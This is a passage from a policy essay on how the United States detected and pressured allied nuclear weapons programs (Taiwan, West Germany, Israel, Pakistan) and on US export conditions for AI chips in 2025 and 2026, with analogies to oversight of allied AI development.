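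Another gap was that inspectors had to know where to look. The Americans suspected laser work mainly at the military's Chungshan institute, whose director had not wanted the team to visit, but they could not rule out similar work elsewhere. A visit in May 1979 went smoothly, and the team found no research in the gray area. By then the United States had recognized Beijing and was letting its defense treaty with Taiwan lapse. Around that time, a senior Taiwanese official had argued at a symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer".

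The biggest gap was the reactor itself. The Americans let it restart on natural uranium for up to two years, with a possible extension, while both sides studied a switch to a less risky fuel. The switch was repeatedly delayed. According to the State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program*, INER's experts criticized the American plan in October 1980 and proposed a partial conversion instead. A written understanding followed only in June 1982. Four years later, Negroponte (1986), in *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, told a State Department colleague that the reactor was still discharging 180 used rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage. Moving them all to the United States would cost around $100 million, and the two sides had not settled who would pay for most of it. ISCAP (2014), the American panel that hears declassification appeals, lists a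 State Department paper on "Assistance to TRR Conversion" dated December 22, 1987. By then the interim arrangement had lasted a decade, and the amount of plutonium in Taiwan's used fuel had grown throughout.

### What Chang could see

Chang joined the Chungshan institute as an army captain in 1967, near the start of the program, and earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering in Tennessee. He told Cheung that all the students Taiwan sent to the United States knew they were there to learn skills for weapons work. After returning to Taiwan in 1977, he led the writing of computer codes that simulated nuclear explosions, and he later became INER's deputy director.

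His accounts of his recruitment differ. He told Cheung that CIA officers approached him again during a trip to the United States in 1980 and that he became a regular informant in 1984. Lo and Chung, in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, a Taipei Times report on his oral history, put the first contact in 1982, which would mean he informed for six years before he left. He passed a lie-detector test and then met a case officer every few months, often near the Shilin night market in Taipei. The officer asked about INER's recent projects, had him photograph sensitive documents and used him to check intelligence from other sources. Much of their talk was about what the government was buying and what people said in meetings.

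Those meetings mattered because the program depended so heavily on Taiwan's intention to build weapons on short notice. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, then Taiwan's military strongman, ordered INER to reach the point where it could produce nuclear weapons within three to six months. Albright and Stricker trace the figure to the military's belief that Taiwan could hold out no longer than that after a Chinese attack began. Taiwan wanted a design proven with computers and conventional explosives, a supply of used fuel, and a plant that could extract the plutonium when the order came. It did not plan to keep a stockpile or conduct a full-scale test. A fighter jet would carry the bomb inside a modified fuel tank.

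Most of the parts had an innocent explanation. The rods came from a research reactor under IAEA safeguards, which Negroponte called "adequate" in the same 1986 memo. They may have been adequate for the fuel, since Taiwan had no need to divert a rod until it decided to build a bomb. But counting the rods would not have revealed Hau's deadline, and a satellite photograph of INER would not have shown what its computers were calculating. The CIA had guessed in 1972 that Taiwan would try to keep a weapons option open without building an arsenal, but it took someone with access to the institute to learn how little time the last step to a bomb was meant to take.

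The separation plant was different because it was a fairly large physical object. Albright and Stricker's institute has published a satellite image of the building, but it looks like any other building unless someone explains what was happening inside. Building the plant broke Taiwan's commitments to the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), relaying a New York Times report, named Chang as the informant who had told Washington about it.

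Chang has claimed a smaller role for himself. In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, he says the "American government had all the evidence" and needed him only to corroborate it. Albright considers him the most crucial informant because he made it impossible for Taiwan to deny the evidence, after years in which American officials "didn't know how to breach this cover story". These accounts are compatible if much of the evidence had originally come from Chang, but confirming that would require the CIA's files.

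### The shutdown

By late 1987 President Chiang was dying and Taiwan was moving from martial law toward elections. Albright and Stricker say the Reagan administration acted because it feared that Hau would seize control and order the weapons built. On January 8, 1988, Chang's wife took their three children to Japan for what she thought was a holiday at Tokyo Disneyland. Chang flew out the next day on a false passport. In Tokyo, a woman handed his wife a letter from him, from which she learned that he worked for the CIA and that the family would never go home.

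He had to leave because the United States was about to use his information. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* explains that the information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him as the source, and that a trial would have embarrassed both governments. Washington gave up its best source on the program when it confronted Taipei. A government with a source inside an ally's AI laboratory would also have to choose between continuing to collect information and acting on it.

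President Chiang died a few days after Chang's departure, and Lee Teng-hui, a reformer, succeeded him. The Reagan administration insisted that Lee sign a new memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research and, this time, get rid of the equipment. Taiwan shut down the research reactor and handed over its heavy water. American specialists oversaw the dismantling of the separation plant, and fifty trucks then filled it with concrete, using most of the island's output for the day. The BBC says Taiwan agreed to end the program within a month. Removing most of the used fuel took a few years.

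According to the BBC, Taiwan was one or two years from a finished bomb, but Burr notes that it had not yet separated any plutonium at the facility American officials found. If Burr is right, Taiwan was still some way short of Hau's target.

Losing Chang mattered less after that because his former employers had much less to hide. Inspectors could see that the reactor was off and the plant was full of concrete, and by late 1988 the United States no longer had significant concerns. An AI program would probably be harder to close this way because model weights are easy to copy.

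### What Beijing learned

China had the strongest interest in knowing whether Taiwan had really stopped. Deng Xiaoping, its leader from 1978, warned that China would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. Beijing was slow to trust the United States to police the program. In the 1970s Chinese diplomats privately accused Washington of abetting it, while American officials were repeatedly trying to restrain it. The diplomats could not see the secret American protests or the inspection reports.

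Albright and Stricker report that the American and Chinese governments later shared limited information about Taiwan's nuclear activities at meetings called "Opera Organizations". This is a rare example of a patron giving a rival information about its own ally's activities. The exchange fell well short of treaty verification because China depended on what the Americans chose to disclose.

### Leverage, insiders and inspection

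Albright and Stricker mainly conclude that a powerful ally may have more leverage over a would-be nuclear state than it believes, if it is persistent. Taiwan gave in although its conflict with China was unresolved and it did not fully trust the United States to save it. If it had refused, it would have lost reactor fuel, essential imports and its closest friend. Albright and Stricker add that few countries are subject to such extreme pressure. This weakens their later case for similar campaigns against Iran and North Korea, which do not depend on American protection.

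Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same history. If Washington had to go back repeatedly to a client this dependent, it should expect less success elsewhere. He thinks secrecy may also have helped, because Chiang, an autocrat, could back down without the public finding out. An elected government that had told voters it was building a national AI industry would find that harder.

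Taiwan depended on the United States throughout, so dependence alone cannot explain why the American effort succeeded in 1988 after failing in 1976 to 1978. By 1988 Washington no longer even had a defense treaty with Taiwan that it could threaten to end. Three other things had changed. The evidence was better, partly because of Chang. Taiwan had a new president, which was not Chang's doing. The Americans also insisted on destroying equipment instead of accepting another assurance, because the 1977 agreement had left a plutonium-producing reactor running.

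The insiders' record is uneven. Hsu correctly identified the man behind the program in 1966, but the State Department was still prepared to let a reactor sale go ahead. Chang's reports carried more weight, partly because Taiwan was by then violating a 1977 agreement. Inspectors' discoveries at the fuel pond and the laboratories had led to that agreement. The inspectors did not catch the plutonium plant that violated it, but because of the agreement, Washington did not have to argue with Taipei over whether the plant was allowed once it was discovered.

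## Pressure on West Germany, Israel and Pakistan

US pressure on allies was less reliable than its eventual success in South Korea and Taiwan suggests. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) notes that about thirty states have at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1945, and that more than half of them were aligned with the United States. Britain and France built arsenals.

The record in three other cases is more mixed. West Germany, a NATO ally, gave up the nuclear option, but scholars disagree about how much American threats had to do with it. Israel and Pakistan, American partners without a defense treaty, both built the bomb. American scientists visited Israel's reactor repeatedly but saw too little to confirm a weapons program. Washington knew a great deal about Pakistan's program but put other aims first.

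### West Germany and the threat of abandonment

West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons was fairly easy to see. In 1954 it had promised only not to build them on its own territory. In July 1956, the New York Times reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer complained to Washington that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States", and his government joined a short-lived project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. Adenauer later suggested to President Kennedy that a change in circumstances could release Germany from its promise. By 1962, the State Department expected pressure within Germany for a national arsenal to grow unless NATO found an acceptable way to share control of nuclear weapons.

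The United States first tried to offer West Germany a larger role through the Multilateral Force, a proposed nuclear fleet that several NATO countries would crew jointly. Britain and France would not support it, the Soviet Union campaigned against it, and President Johnson quietly dropped it around the end of 1964.

The United States also found that its economic power over West Germany had limits. Keeping American troops there drained dollars from the US economy, so Washington wanted Bonn to offset the cost by buying American weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that he could not accept the drain if the payments stopped. A year into the 1964 offset agreement, West Germany had paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion it had promised. This dispute was about money, but it suggests that hints of troop cuts would not easily have forced a bigger concession on nuclear weapons.

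Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that security guarantees alone may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, and that the patron may also have to threaten to abandon it militarily. As Miller (2016) explains in *Article Review 50*, an ally in a dangerous neighborhood can never be sure its patron will always protect it, so it will want nuclear weapons as a hedge even while the patron's troops are on its soil. To stop it, the patron has to threaten to leave if the program continues and promise to stay if it ends. Whether this works depends on how much the ally needs the patron's protection. Miller finds Gerzhoy's account of West Germany convincing and thinks it helps explain why 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

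He also objects that Gerzhoy does not specify how many troops or how much consultation would reassure an ally, and that the loss of the Multilateral Force seems to have undermined American assurances in this case. He finds it unclear why an ally would begin a program if it could foresee the pressure. Miller answers that the United States had no credible reputation for enforcing nonproliferation before the 1970s, so the West Germans may not have expected such harsh treatment.

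The most explicit threat in the record came in February 1968, when the United States wanted West Germany to sign the NPT. National Security Adviser Walt Rostow told Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and "might well be destroyed". Kiesinger never signed the treaty, and Lanoszka doubts that the threat was decisive. German leaders had already decided against an independent arsenal, the Johnson administration had generally chosen persuasion over threats, and Barzel's memo to Kiesinger about the conversation apparently left the threat out.

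His successor, Willy Brandt, signed the treaty on November 28, 1969, within weeks of taking office. By then Washington and Moscow had made concessions, including a treaty term of 25 years and a role for European inspectors instead of a purely international force. Brandt also wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and his offer would not have been credible if West Germany hadn't signed. One American document credited progress to an "absence of pressure".

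Lanoszka makes a good case that no single threat was the cause. But he also quotes Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr, who warned in 1968 that "straining our relationship with our protector" was a serious matter, and Brandt himself, who feared that nobody would defend Germany if it stayed outside the treaty. German leaders knew what they stood to lose without Rostow telling them. Dependence probably limited their choices, even though American officials had trouble turning it into specific demands.

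### Israel and the Dimona visits

When Kennedy took office in 1961, he made it a priority to have American scientists visit Israel's reactor complex at Dimona regularly. The visits began that May. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* describes the tours of 1961 and 1962 as stage-managed. The tours left American officials suspicious.

In April 1963 the American ambassador asked for two visits a year to Dimona with full access, beginning in May. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion offered one visit a year, "such as have already taken place", starting in late 1963 or early 1964, according to a State Department memo by Brubeck (1963), in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. On July 5 Kennedy told the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support for Israel "could be seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about its nuclear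 work. The National Security Archive, which published the letter, calls it in effect an ultimatum and notes that the United States had not helped to build Dimona and that Israel had broken no international agreement. Kennedy therefore lacked the legal leverage that Washington later had over South Korea's reactor fuel.

The visits continued but gave the wrong impression. Cohen and Burr recount that inspectors found no evidence of weapons work in 1964 or 1965, and that most officials in the Johnson administration wrongly believed Israel had no plans to make plutonium for weapons. Robert Webber, the science attaché at the embassy in Tel Aviv, was one of the few who thought otherwise. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, also reported that Israeli scientists were "very certain that such weapons were necessary" and knew how to make them. Conversations with scientists were a better guide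 than the visits their government controlled. By 1967 American intelligence was asking whether Israel was producing weapons-grade plutonium and deceiving the United States, according to the National Security Archive's *We Are Not a Satellite of America* (2024).

Meanwhile, Washington was becoming less willing to force the issue. The Soviet Union was selling more arms to Egypt and Syria, and the Johnson administration responded by selling Israel tanks and combat aircraft. American teams visited Dimona every year from 1965 to 1967, but Johnson gave up the threat behind the visits. Taliaferro (2019) is therefore not quite accurate when he writes in *Defending Frenemies* that Johnson abandoned Kennedy's demands for inspections. Congress also made it hard to tie arms sales to nuclear concessions.

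In autumn 1969 President Nixon reached an understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir in which the United States accommodated a nuclear-armed Israel in exchange for certain guarantees. By then the problem was no longer a lack of information, but better intelligence might have led to a confrontation earlier, while Kennedy was still prepared to have one.

### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

American policy toward Pakistan changed several times while Pakistan's nuclear program advanced. In 1975 and 1976 the Ford administration offered advanced fighter aircraft in return for nuclear restraint. In April 1979 President Carter cut off aid under a law that penalized countries for acquiring enrichment technology. Pakistan was building an enrichment plant at Kahuta, and American intelligence about it was "definitive", according to The Friday Times' *The Nuclear Gospel According to Larry Pressler*.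 The sanctions did not stop the work. Pakistani officials insisted on an "unfettered right" to do as they wished, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to resist it. The Reagan administration provided $1.4 billion in military assistance and looked for ways around American nonproliferation law. In exchange, Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, promised not to cross four nuclear "red lines".

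American officials knew that Zia was breaking his promises. He had agreed not to enrich uranium above 5%, far below weapons grade. In a June 1986 memo, Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" and would believe he could do so "with impunity" unless Washington applied real pressure. The memo appears in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. In spring 1987, senior State Department officials warned that if Zia went much further, he would openly violate his pledge "not to embarrass the President".

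The Pressler amendment of 1985 allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not have a nuclear explosive device. An honest finding could have ended the aid and endangered the Afghan war effort, so the Reagan administration had a reason to avoid one. The certifications continued until 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. President George H. W. Bush then cut off the aid because, according to a review in South Asian Voices, he had no basis for saying that Pakistan lacked a device. By then the program was too far along for the cutoff to reverse it.

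The Pakistani case is the clearest evidence that an insider would not have been enough. A better-placed spy could have told Washington more about Kahuta, but Adelman's memo already contained the information a president needed to act.

### What stops an ally

Scholars offer competing explanations for these outcomes. Kogan (2013), in *Coercing Allies*, compares South Korea and Taiwan with Israel and Pakistan and concludes that denial stops allied programs and punishment does not. Denial takes away the means to build a weapon, for instance by removing equipment, while punishment imposes penalties for trying to build one. Kogan thinks intrusive inspections can also demoralize the people working on a program. These measures are easier to impose on an ally that depends heavily on the United States, and Washington may not even have to offer such an ally anything in return. For less dependent allies,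 economic rewards and limited military aid will not be enough, and even full-scale punishment will fail.

Taiwan fits this argument well. *Proliferation Among Friends* (Kogan, 2013) points out that repeated threats to Taiwan's security and civilian nuclear program did not change its mind, whereas uncovering and dismantling the work did. South Korea fits less neatly, because the threat to its reactor loan (punishment) coincided with France's hesitation over the plant (denial). In both countries, American specialists could remove equipment only if the government let them, so some pressure had to come before denial.

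Lanoszka argues that alliances are better at keeping an ally from starting a program than at ending one. An ally usually starts because it has begun to doubt its patron, often after the patron withdraws troops or plans to. If the patron then threatens to abandon it, the threat confirms the fear that led to the program. Gerzhoy would presumably reply that the patron also promises to stay if the ally complies. But the ally already doubts the patron's word. Korda (2018) similarly warns that relying on guarantees alone or threats alone is likely to encourage an ally to hedge by building the ability to act alone while formally staying within the rules.

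According to Lanoszka, a patron's best source of leverage is the ally's economic and technological reliance on it. Sanctions are most promising when they block the credit, technology and materials that the ally's nuclear program needs. South Korea was easy to pressure because its weapons program was primitive and it needed American help with its economy and reactors. West Germany was much harder to pressure because its economy was strong and its civilian nuclear industry was among the most advanced in the world. Lanoszka does not discuss AI, but these nuclear cases suggest that withholding chips should work better on an ally than threatening to withdraw troops, as long as the ally cannot make the chips or buy them elsewhere.

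Miller gives American coercion more credit. He argues that the campaigns against South Korea and Taiwan deterred other governments from starting nuclear programs by showing them that the United States would impose sanctions. Reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable found his evidence for this convincing from the mid-1970s onward. Lanoszka objects that Washington applied the pressure quietly, so other governments may not have noticed, and that South Korea and Taiwan both later resumed suspicious work. The disagreement is hard to settle because a government deterred early may leave no program for historians to study.

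None of these arguments explains why the United States pressed some countries hard and excused others. Taliaferro attributes the difference to Washington's other goals. He expects presidents to coerce an ally when the regional balance of power favors the United States and threats to its interests are distant. When the balance is unfavorable and the threats are near, they are more likely to offer inducements or accept the program. Opposition in Congress can prevent either course or lead to a mixture of the two. In East Asia, stopping Taiwan's bomb helped Washington win over China against the Soviet Union. In the Middle East and South Asia, Washington armed Israel and Pakistan to contain the Soviet Union, and it put containment ahead of nonproliferation.

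Pakistan is a useful test because American priorities changed while the country and its program stayed the same. As Taliaferro would predict, Washington imposed sanctions before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, relaxed them during the war and restored them afterward. But Carter was willing to use sanctions in 1979 and they still failed, which supports Kogan's point about less dependent allies. The military aid of the 1980s probably made Pakistan more dependent on the United States, but the war also made the United States more dependent on Pakistan, so leverage depends partly on what the patron needs from the ally.

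### Comparing the five countries

The ratings below are rough judgments based on the historical accounts.

| Country | Dependence on the United States | Quality of intelligence | US willingness to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | High, for protection and reactor finance | Good on the French plant, poor on later experiments | High from 1975 | Canceled the plant and suspended the weapons program in 1976; small unreported experiments followed |
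| Taiwan | High, for protection, fuel and trade | Good, with gaps | Low in the 1960s, then high, but satisfied with promises until 1988 | Program dismantled from 1988 |
| West Germany | High for protection, lower economically | Good on its general aims | Mixed, because Washington feared damaging NATO | No bomb; signed the NPT in 1969 and kept a large civilian nuclear industry |
| Israel | Moderate, with a reactor that owed nothing to Washington | Poor for most of the 1960s | High in 1963, low by 1969 | Built the bomb |
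| Pakistan | Low in 1979, higher in the 1980s | Good | High in 1979 and 1990, low in between | Built the bomb |

Pakistan shows that a patron with good intelligence will not always act on it. Carter's failure there also shows that pressure from a willing patron may not work, and West Germany shows that an ally may renounce nuclear weapons partly for reasons of its own.

The five countries cannot show how much each factor matters. Even rating dependence, intelligence and willingness only as high or low gives eight combinations, more than five countries can cover. The table has no long period in which a highly dependent ally faced a well-informed but unwilling patron. The nearest example is Taiwan in early 1967, when the State Department ignored good information and declined to block a reactor sale. Taiwan then dropped the purchase for other reasons.

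It would also be circular to call Israel less dependent because it resisted, and Kennedy evidently thought in 1963 that he had something to threaten it with. Lanoszka suggests a measure that does not rely on hindsight, the ally's trade with the patron as a share of its economy, though that would miss dependence on one crucial item such as reactor fuel or chips. The cases also differ in timing, since Kennedy confronted Israel before the NPT existed, while South Korea had already ratified the treaty when Washington pressed it to give up the French plant. Finally, the record omits any ally that hid its program successfully.

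### Detection without enforcement

Treaty verification does not guarantee action either. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park (2026) argue that detection and enforcement are separate functions, and that critics often blame the NPT and the IAEA for failing to enforce compliance, which neither has the power to do. Their example is North Korea, an adversary of the United States. It told the IAEA that it had reprocessed fuel once, in 1990, and separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993, and their samples indicated three rounds of reprocessing. IAEA officials estimated that North Korea might have 7 to 14 kilograms. When North Korea refused access to two waste sites, the agency's board declared it in violation and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

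North Korea still built the bomb, but the Security Council based its demand for compliance on the IAEA's finding rather than on any government's intelligence. In Pakistan's case, by contrast, the evidence of broken promises was in classified American memos, and the administration could decide what to do with it. A public finding by an international body cannot make governments act, but it makes it harder for one of them to pretend that nothing has happened. The IAEA also helps with what Peh and Park call the "disclosure dilemma", in which governments hesitate to share what they know about a violation because doing so could expose their sources. Its confidentiality rules are meant to encourage them to share it.

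It is no longer clear that the United States would act against an ally even over nuclear weapons. Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and Its Discontents*, describes a growing debate over whether it should tolerate allies that acquire them. Supporters of tolerance say that nuclear-armed allies could defend themselves, reduce the burden on American forces and let Washington concentrate on China. Dalton lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly states with some public debate about a nuclear option. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025), a study of the South Korean debate, notes that the United States has accommodated Israel and India but finds it unclear how Washington would respond to South Korean proliferation.

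Dalton opposes tolerance, mainly because he expects more nuclear-armed allies to bring more crises, more arms racing and a greater risk that someone uses the weapons. He adds that nuclear weapons tend to outlast friendly relations between states. Pakistan's program, which Washington had overlooked, became a source of technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya. He also thinks the United States has less power to coerce its allies than it once did. Allies have already seen it use economic and security pressure against them for other purposes, so they have probably planned for the risk of abandonment. If he is right, a patron that often threatens its allies will have less leverage when it discovers something it really wants to stop.

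For an allied AI program, then, one has to ask whether Washington would find out, whether the ally needs American chips or cloud services, what Washington would lose by acting, and whether it would accept that loss. A government's general statements about AI safety are weak evidence that it would. Better evidence would be a law that requires a response, or a past case in which the government enforced a rule against a partner even though doing so harmed its own interests. The Pressler amendment shows that even a law may not be enough if the president decides whether its conditions have been met.

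The Trump administration wants allies to help the United States win the AI race against China. That gives it a reason to overlook a risky program in a friendly country, much as the war in Afghanistan gave Reagan a reason to overlook Kahuta. Beijing would know this and have another reason to doubt American assurances about allies.

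## US conditions on AI chip exports, 2025 to 2026

The US government had little legal claim over Israel's reactor because it had not helped to build it, but it has a much stronger claim over AI chips. Nearly all the best chips depend on American technology, and American export law applies to them wherever they end up. The government drew up three sets of conditions for exporting them in 2025 and 2026. It never enforced the first, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and it withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026. A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

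American control over nuclear fuel and reactors gave US officials a reason to ask what South Korea and Taiwan were doing with them. Chip controls could do the same if buyers had to explain what they were training. So far, buyers and sellers have mostly had to show that neither the chips nor their computing power will go to China.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its H100 chip in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Another company may build it into a server elsewhere in Asia and ship the server to Malaysia, so the chip may never enter the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still control the sale through the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends American export law to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose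 essential equipment is itself a direct product of American technology or software. Chip designers and factories almost everywhere use American software and machines, so the rule covers practically all advanced AI chips.

BIS decides which chips count as advanced by their total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, BIS takes the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

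1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, puts chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more in the most tightly controlled category.

Whether a chip covered by US export law needs a license depends on where it is going, who is buying it and how it will be used. Since 2023, BIS has required a license for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips are going somewhere else. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this rule in guidance dated May 31. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan therefore needs a license for chips that a Japanese company can buy without one. The law also covers resale, whether within the same country or to another.

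When a buyer does need a license, BIS can attach conditions to it. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen its own customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely, and it limits shipments to China to half of what the seller ships to American customers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States also has to test samples of the chips, and BIS considers the physical security of the installation site. The Diffusion Rule would have required applicants to submit a purchase order for the exact quantity, and the March 2026 draft would have added visits by American officials.

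Once the chips are installed, BIS can punish a broken promise mainly by refusing the next shipment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. China, Russia and the other embargoed countries stayed under the existing bans. A favored group of 18 included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and most of Western Europe, and companies based in these places could generally buy chips without a license. All other countries fell into a middle group, with limits on how many chips they could buy. This group included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and Portugal.

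*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) converts some of the limits into numbers of H100s. Its figures imply the same TPP of about 15,800 per H100.

| Buyer in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country, through ordinary licenses, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
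| One specially approved data center company in one country, by the end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |

A government could have as much as doubled its country's allocation by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. Large cloud companies based in the United States or the favored group could also build in middle-group countries, but they could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one of them.

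The Diffusion Rule came close to defining what allies in the middle group could build. BIS set the limits for specially approved companies about a year, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It wanted these countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". A Polish company could have trained whatever it liked, but it would not have had enough chips in Poland to compete with the leading American developers. Kogan calls this denial, and it requires little inside information because American officials would only have had to track the chips.

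The favored group had no such limit. A buyer in Japan or Germany had to sign a one-time certification that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models, pass the chips on to companies from outside the favored group, or send them to users or for purposes that American export law already prohibited. The seller had to send this certification to BIS only if the buyer's chips came to at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

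BIS wrote that worldwide licensing would give the US government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of advanced chips. In a close ally, the government would mostly have learned who owned the largest clusters. The buyer's promises covered what it might do for other people, so training an ordinary AI model for itself would not have broken any of them.

The Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy explain that companies could not store the controlled weights in embargoed countries and could export them only to companies from the favored group, under strict cybersecurity standards. BIS considered weights, which are easily copied, an even greater risk than chips.

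India and Israel complained about being left out of the favored group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought BIS should have included Israel, Switzerland and the whole European Union, including Poland and Portugal, because these countries posed little risk of smuggling and excluding them harmed US diplomacy. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

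### Chips for assurances in the Gulf

The administration then bargained with governments one at a time. Its most important early deals were with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, American partners without a defense treaty. Washington could trade licenses for advanced chips, which both countries had needed since 2023, partly because the Biden administration worried that the chips would end up in China.

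The Biden administration had found this sort of bargaining slow. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recount that the administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42 and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. The licensing delays frustrated both companies.

In May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build. The Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centers and the Emirates would invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as their own. The Emirati government also promised to bring its national security rules closer to Washington's and to keep American technology from being diverted. That November, the department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy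 the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

Based on Nvidia's published speeds, a GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so each company could buy chips totaling about 2.1 billion TPP. That is more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire middle-group country through ordinary licenses, even if its government had given the assurances required to double its allocation. The Trump administration asked for investment and some of the same assurances as its predecessor, and was willing to sell more in return.

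Far less is public about whether the Gulf governments have kept their commitments. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Washington had required assurances from the Saudi government before Saudi Arabia could buy advanced chips, but they did not describe any check on those assurances. The American operators in Abu Dhabi would be well placed to notice a breach. But the announced terms are about investment and keeping technology away from China, so a model that G42 trained for the UAE government would not obviously break them.

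### The draft of March 2026

In early 2026, the Commerce Department considered applying the Gulf approach to all countries, including close allies. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that exporters would have needed US permission for nearly every sale of AI chips abroad.

Press accounts differ on how the conditions would have increased with the size of the purchase. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, which summarized Bloomberg's reporting, mentioned agreements between governments only for clusters of 200,000 chips. Alper and Nellis worked from a copy of the draft, and in their account governments would have become involved much earlier:

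- Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could still need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to run software that stopped anyone from linking them to others in a larger cluster.
- Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government to Washington.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits by American export control officials.
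- For 200,000 chips or more, Washington was considering whether to demand investment in American AI data centers or security guarantees.

Under this plan, American officials could have visited a large data center in Britain or Japan, checked the number of chips against the license, and asked who was using them. The Diffusion Rule would have required nothing comparable of those countries.

However, neither account mentions a requirement to tell the visitors what models the chips were training. Alper and Nellis add that the draft did not deal with model weights. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told them that the plan could help stop chips from being diverted to China, but that its worldwide scope suggested officials wanted "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than security. The Commerce Department was open about its interest in bargaining, saying it was discussing how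 to formalize the approach it had used in the Middle East.

The department withdrew the plan on March 13, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for review. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the department gave no reason. A former official told Freifeld that the administration was probably divided over how to combine American dominance in AI with national security. A Trump administration official described all discussion of the plan as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

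The episode is weak evidence about what the US government would do if it suspected an ally of dangerous AI work. It does show that officials seriously considered inspecting allied data centers, could draft such a requirement without negotiating a treaty, and quickly dropped the idea.

### Chip diversion and rented computing power

The rule now in force deals with a narrower problem, which is that Chinese companies can get around American controls. Someone in a third country can buy chips and secretly resell them to China. A Chinese company can buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, as BIS said in 2025 that some had done. It can also rent time over the internet on chips that stay outside China.

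Chip smuggling is hard to stop one country at a time. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that it appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and they expected it to move again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is a prominent recent suspect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

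Renting chips through the cloud was generally legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that the company could not have bought without a license. BIS (2026) announced in November that it was closing this gap, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule.

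### The rule in force since November 2026

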